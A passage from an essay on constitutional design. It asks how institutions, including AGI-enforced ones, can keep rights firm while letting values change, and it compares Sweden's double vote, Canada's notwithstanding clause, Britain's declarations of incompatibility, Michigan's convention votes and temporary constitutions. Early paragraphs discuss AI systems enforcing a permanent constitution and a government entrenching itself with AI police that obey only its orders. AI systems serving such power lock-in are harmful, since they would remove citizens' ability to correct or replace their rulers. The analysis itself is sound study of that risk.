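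Engineers could reduce this risk by building enforcers of several different designs, though systems that learned from the same books and court cases might still miss the same mistakes. An outsider with a good argument might point these out, so an institution that blocks such arguments to prevent drift loses its best chance of finding them.

An institution enforcing a constitution could not easily stop philosophy while letting technology continue, because new technology raises moral questions. Once engineers can copy minds, for example, the institution has to decide what a person is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that most goals depend on other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts change. Their answer for the most cautious institutions is to halt technology too, but few people would accept that to protect a bill of rights.

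They also worry about hacking, since a successful attack might do more damage in a world with highly centralised power, and that the AI systems might be able to suffer. If so, the republic could commit a moral catastrophe by constantly testing and resetting them to protect human rights.

### Would anyone choose this?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Disagreement between powerful groups would be a bigger obstacle than cost, but the three suggest that these groups might overcome it by designing AI systems to enforce a compromise. A compromise enforced by AGI might never expire, unlike the 1787 protection for the slave trade, which was also a compromise but expired after twenty years.

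MacAskill thinks some people would try to enforce a constitution for thousands of years, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and because anyone with strong values has a reason to keep power from their opponents. Fear could be another reason. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if AI sped up history, so that wars and revolutions came at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. People might accept a great deal of control in exchange for peace.

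Rulers could secure thousands of years of power in stages. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. A world government that is very likely to last 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After ten periods, it would have ruled for 10,230 years.

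A government that is "very likely" to succeed in each period may still be unlikely to succeed in all of them. If its chance of completing each period is 90 per cent, its chance of completing all ten periods is only 35 per cent. If the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. So the rulers have to get better at holding power as well as plan further ahead.

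Rulers might also begin by protecting only their own position and later lock in particular laws or values. The Covenant allows a government to suspend free expression and voting in an emergency. A government could, for example, use that time to replace its police with AI systems that obey only its orders, and then nobody could make it end the emergency.

MacAskill hopes societies could extend periods of reflection in the same way, perhaps starting with a constitution that lasts only a year. One reader objected that a series of ever longer constitutions would itself gradually lead to lock-in. That danger is much smaller if the people who vote on each renewal can still refuse it, which requires the police and the army to obey a refusal.

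## Which arrangements hold rights firm and still let values change?

Founders can make a right hard to repeal without making repeal impossible. Auerbach, Lenk and colleagues report in their *Editorial* (2017) for a journal issue on constitutions and future generations that the contributors all wanted to keep a simple majority from deciding some questions, but rejected clauses meant to last forever. Countries have tried several such arrangements, and some that protect free speech fairly well would do little for a prisoner facing torture.

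### Two votes with an election in between

Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but it has to vote twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove members who support a change they dislike. Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026) describes a package of amendments that parliament approved on 20 May 2026 and the newly elected parliament confirmed on 11 November. The package makes abortion a constitutional right. It also allows laws that take Swedish citizenship from some dual nationals, such as those convicted of crimes that seriously harm the country's vital interests, and laws that restrict freedom of association for criminal groups.

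The delay between the two votes was short, at less than six months. Members also had to accept or reject the whole package, which passed by 292 votes to 51. According to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution*, the Left Party and the Greens supported the abortion right but voted against the package because of the citizenship and association rules. Parliament can't learn much from an election about what voters think of three separate changes when members will vote on them as one.

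Before the election, parliament had also provisionally approved a stricter rule. If the new parliament confirmed it, the second vote would require a two-thirds majority from April 2027. The Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party, objected that this would in practice give the Social Democrats a veto, as Fria Tider's *Bara SD röstade ja till folkomröstning* reports. The rule would not have stopped the 2026 package, which 84 per cent of all members supported.

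In Nevada, a constitutional amendment that citizens propose has to win two general elections in a row. In 2022 about 53 per cent voted for open primaries and ranked-choice voting, but in 2024 about 53 per cent voted against, so the proposal failed.

A delay works only if the election comes after the first vote. In El Salvador, voters had already chosen the second assembly when the first one approved the change to the amendment rule.

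### How much does a delay protect?

Suppose a majority hostile to free speech has a 20 per cent chance of winning any given election in the small republic, and the constitution allows repeal only after three such wins in a row. If the elections are independent, the chance of such a majority winning the next three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Election results are rarely independent, because the same voters, newspapers and grievances remain four years later. Suppose a hostile majority has a 20 per cent chance of winning the first election and, after each win, an 80 per cent chance of winning the next. Its chance of winning three in a row is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 per cent. That is 16 times the 0.8 per cent chance it would have if the elections were independent and it had a 20 per cent chance in each.

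The rule also applies to good reforms. Suppose the constitution contains an old ban on blasphemy, and each election has a 60% chance of producing a majority that would repeal it.

| | Majority hostile to free speech | Majority for ending the blasphemy ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the next election | 20% | 60% |
| Wins the next three, if elections are independent | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Wins the next three, if each win makes the chance of another 0.8 | 12.8% | 38.4% |

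When majorities tend to persist, reformers wait an average of 2.3 elections if they need only one win and about seven if they need three in a row. If elections come every four years, the three-win rule adds about 19 years, during which the state can go on jailing people for blasphemy.

The protection also weakens over time. If hostile majorities persist as above and still win a fifth of elections overall, they have a 77 per cent chance of winning at least once in a century of 25 elections, and a 56 per cent chance of winning three times in a row. If elections were independent, the three-win rule would cut the risk from almost 100 per cent to about 14 per cent. The rule helps less when majorities persist because a delay blocks only majorities that don't last, and an unjust majority can last as long as a just one.

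### Making rights easier to add than to cut

The republic could avoid delaying some reforms by requiring three wins only for changes that reduce rights. Ecuador's 2008 constitution has a rule of this kind. Two-thirds of its National Assembly can pass many amendments, but an amendment that restricts rights requires an elected constituent assembly, and voters must approve both the decision to call one and the text it writes. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution goes further by barring any amendment that eliminates or reduces the rights it lists, while allowing amendments that add new ones.

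Someone must decide whether an amendment restricts a right. In 2014 the party of Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, proposed 17 amendments. The Constitutional Court allowed the National Assembly to consider 16 of them, including one that declared communication a public service, which journalists feared would justify state control of the press. The Court required a constituent assembly only for a proposal to narrow the lawsuits people can bring to defend their rights. The National Assembly passed the communication amendment in 2015, and the Court annulled it on procedural grounds three years later.

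The classification is sometimes hard even for an honest court, because one person's new right can restrict another person's old one. Supporters of Ireland's right to life of the unborn thought it added a right, while opponents thought it took one away. Sweden's package plainly did both. A country with an asymmetric rule would have to vote on the parts of such a package separately, and it would need a court willing to insist on that.

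Making rights easy to add could also entrench privileges. If adding a right took 51 votes in the republic's assembly and removing one took 67, a narrow majority could give landlords a constitutional right to evict tenants without notice, and 34 members could then protect it indefinitely. The founders would need to allow the easy route only for expanding rights already on the list, or require a large majority for new rights too.

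### An override that expires

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, lets legislatures suspend some rights for a limited time. Under section 33, known as the notwithstanding clause, parliament or a provincial legislature can declare by a simple majority that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. These include free expression, freedom of religion, equality and protection from cruel and unusual punishment, but not the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and an election must be held within that time.

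The expiry date has sometimes worked as intended. In 1988 Quebec used the clause to protect a law requiring outdoor commercial signs to be in French only. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the law violated freedom of expression, and Quebec relaxed it that year instead of renewing the override. In 2022 Ontario used the clause in a law that barred school workers from striking, then repealed the law the same month after a public backlash.

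But renewal can become routine. Quebec has protected several public pension laws from equality claims since 1986 and has renewed that protection seven times. In CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*, the law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron says that governments long avoided the notwithstanding clause because they feared it would hurt them politically, and that they have used it more often since the taboo broke.

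The most disputed use of section 33 is in Quebec's 2019 secularism law, known as Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers, judges and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law (CityNews, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law*, 2026). All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly used section 33. The province renewed its use of section 33 in 2024 and has to decide whether to renew it again in 2029.

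The judges disagreed about whether an override can last forever. According to the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), three held that a legislature need only meet the formal requirements. Three others held that it may not use the clause to impair a right permanently or extinguish it. The seventh, Justice Sheilah Martin, left the question open. Canada therefore has not settled whether a government can make a temporary override permanent by renewing it every five years. The three judges who saw a limit had the better view, because the clause makes overrides expire, but a court that applied their view would have to decide how many renewals are too many.

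The English Montreal School Board led the challenge. Its chair, Joe Ortona, called the ruling "the end of the legal road" and said the board would keep raising the law at elections. Elections are a weak remedy here because the law falls most heavily on Muslim women who wear headscarves, and they are a small share of Quebec's voters. Because of that burden, three judges would have struck down the ban on symbols under a Charter section that guarantees rights equally to men and women and that section 33 cannot override. The other four read that section as a guide to interpreting other rights, not as a separate right.

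Because voting rights are exempt from section 33, the Court could still enforce them. It unanimously struck down the part of Bill 21 that required members of Quebec's legislature to uncover their faces while working, because the right to stand for office includes the right to serve. In 2025, it had used the right to vote to strike down, by five votes to four, an Ontario law that limited what groups other than parties could spend on political advertising in the year before an election. Ontario had used section 33 to protect that law from free expression claims.

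Most political speech has no such protection. If the republic's government had the same power, it could close the editor's newspaper for five years. Voters would then have to decide whether to keep the override without being able to read its best-known critic.

### Courts that declare but do not strike down

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 always leaves the final decision to Parliament. A court must interpret a statute to fit the European Convention on Human Rights if it can. If it can't, a higher court may declare the statute incompatible with the Convention. The statute stays in force, and the person who brought the case may gain nothing immediately. Ministers can then ask Parliament to change the law, amend it by order, which is faster, or do nothing.

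Legislators usually act when a court finds that a law violates rights. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the government could not single out foreign terrorism suspects for indefinite detention without trial. The following March, Parliament replaced the detention power with restrictions that applied to citizens too. The suspects still in prison stayed there for almost three months after the ruling.

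Parliament is least likely to act on a declaration of incompatibility when the people it would help are unpopular. In 2007, a Scottish court declared the ban on voting by convicted prisoners incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The House of Commons backed the ban by 234 votes to 22 in 2011, and the government later made only small administrative changes.

Britain's record may also depend on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Someone who wins a declaration and sees no change can take the case there, and the court's judgment binds Britain under international law. A country not subject to such a court might ignore declarations more often.

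Canada may now combine section 33, its expiring override of Charter rights, with court declarations that a law violates those rights. In the Bill 21 case, four of the seven judges held that courts may issue such declarations even while section 33 keeps the law in force. A declaration could inform the voters and politicians who decide whether to renew the override. According to Torys, a majority thought Bill 21 violated Charter rights, but the Court issued no formal declaration. Three of the four judges wanted one, but Martin thought it unnecessary because she would have struck down the relevant parts of the law.

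### A vote on whether to start again

Michigan's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 16 years whether they want a convention to revise it. If they say yes, they elect 148 delegates, whose text must win another statewide vote. The interval is close to Jefferson's 19 years, but the constitution stays in force unless voters replace it, which avoids the gap in authority that worried Madison.

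Michigan voters again rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. With 16 per cent of votes counted, 75.6 per cent were against, and the Associated Press had already called the result, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). Voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010, with 66.6 per cent against in 2010, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026).

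Voters who reject a constitutional convention may still dislike parts of the constitution. CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention* (2026) reports that opponents feared lobbyists would use a convention to undo amendments that voters had passed separately. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* describes how New Yorkers, who vote on a convention every 20 years, rejected one in 2017 after unions, environmental groups and Planned Parenthood warned that wealthy interests could use it to weaken existing rights. A convention called to change one clause puts all the others at risk, so people who value their existing rights have a reason to vote no.

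The vote still gives a say to voters under 34, none of whom had been old enough to vote on a Michigan convention before. CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* reports an October poll in which support for a convention was 26 per cent overall but 45 per cent among voters aged 18 to 29, the highest of any age group.

Small details of a voting rule can decide the result. To call a constitutional convention, Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so a voter who skipped the question in effect voted no. Voters changed this rule in 1960 and the following April approved the convention that produced the present constitution.

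Florida uses a commission instead of a convention. Every 20 years its members propose changes to particular clauses, and voters decide on them without reopening the rest of the constitution. This is less frightening than a convention, but a commission can still bundle its proposals. In 2018 the commission combined bans on offshore oil drilling and indoor vaping in one amendment, which voters approved.

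### Constitutions with an end date

MacAskill would give the whole constitution an end date. In his example, the leading country in AI has built human-level systems that reliably do what people want, and it invites delegates from every country to a constitutional convention. The delegates have one month to write a constitution for the world, covering questions such as who may use resources in space and what rights AIs have. If they need longer, they can adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. He thinks the process could take months or thousands of years, and that delegates would know more when deciding on each extension than anyone does now.

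In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill recommends that every major new institution of this kind should need reauthorization after a set period. His precedent is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States quickly got an interim agreement giving it 60.1 per cent of the voting shares, and in return promised to renegotiate later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that talks began in 1969 and definitive agreements took effect in 1973.

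The promise held, but the United States needed other countries to use the network. A world government with obedient AI police would not depend on its partners in the same way, so it could refuse to renegotiate.

South Africa used a temporary constitution to keep some rights fixed. The parties that negotiated the end of apartheid wrote an interim constitution in 1993, with 34 principles that the final one had to satisfy, including protection for all universally accepted fundamental rights. An elected assembly then wrote the final text. It could decide a great deal, but it could not drop the bill of rights. The Constitutional Court refused to certify the first version in September 1996 because it broke several of the principles, and approved a revised one in December.

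A temporary constitution can also become permanent without anyone planning it. West Germany's founders called their 1949 text a Basic Law rather than a constitution because they expected it to last only until the country reunited, but Germany kept it after reunification in 1990. Most Germans seem glad of this, but founders who want a constitution to expire have to include an end date that takes effect unless people act to keep it.

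Jacob Watts objected, in a comment on MacAskill's proposal, that ever longer constitutions lead to lock-in. His objection has merit if the terms grow quickly. If the first constitution lasted a year and each one after it lasted twice as long as the one before, the eighth would last 128 years, and most people who came of age in its first few decades would die without ever voting on it. Capping each term at about 20 years would prevent this, provided that nobody could raise the cap as part of a renewal.

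Watts also doubted that reflection would lead to more reflection the way power leads to more power. People who have spent a year reflecting may change their minds about whether they want another, and MacAskill's proposal depends on their choosing well.

### Comparing the devices

| Device | What stays fixed | Who can change it | How fast | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes with an election between | The right, until a second legislature agrees | Two successive legislatures | Less than six months between votes in Sweden in 2026 | A hostile majority wins twice |
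| Higher threshold for cuts | Rights already in the text | A very large majority or special assembly for cuts, fewer people for additions | Quickly for additions, slowly for cuts | A court treats a cut as something else |
| Expiring override | Rights the override can't touch, such as voting in Canada | A simple majority | At once, for up to five years at a time | Renewal becomes routine |
| Declaration of incompatibility | Nothing, beyond the courts' power to criticise a law while the Act lasts | A simple majority | Whenever the legislature chooses | The legislature ignores the court |
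| Scheduled convention vote | The date of the vote | Voters, and the delegates they elect | Every 16 years in Michigan | People fear for the rights they have |
| Temporary constitution | The end date and any principles attached to it | Whoever negotiates the next one | At the end of each term | Terms grow longer, or those in power refuse to renegotiate |

### Free speech and torture

Delaying a repeal until the next election works well for the core of free speech, such as the right to criticise the government, because the editor can keep publishing and her readers can campaign against the repeal in the meantime. An expiring override would silence her before the voters had a say. A country that wants an override should exempt political speech from it, as Canada exempts the right to vote.

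For disputed kinds of speech, an override or a declaration may work better. Reasonable people disagree about how to regulate advertising and hate speech, and a legislature that gets the rules wrong can correct them after a public debate. A three-election rule would make those mistakes last for decades.

Section 33 lets a Canadian legislature suspend the Charter's protection against cruel and unusual punishment for up to five years at a time, though treaties would still forbid torture. The time limit would not protect someone whom the police tortured in the second year. If a court could only declare that a law violated rights, the torturers would keep their legal powers until Parliament acted. The ban on torture therefore needs courts that can strike down a law immediately.

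The ban on torture also suits a much higher threshold for cuts than for additions. The main drawback of a high threshold is that it delays justified reforms, and it's hard to think of a justified reform that would legalise torture. People may want to extend the ban, for instance to long solitary confinement, and they could do that under the lower threshold for additions. If the country called a constitutional convention, it could make the ban a condition of the convention's mandate, as South Africa did with its principles.

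These devices control only what the law allows, and police who torture usually do it in secret and deny it. States that join a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture agree to let independent inspectors visit prisons and police cells and speak to detainees in private. The republic could protect the inspectors' right of entry with the same high threshold as the ban on torture.
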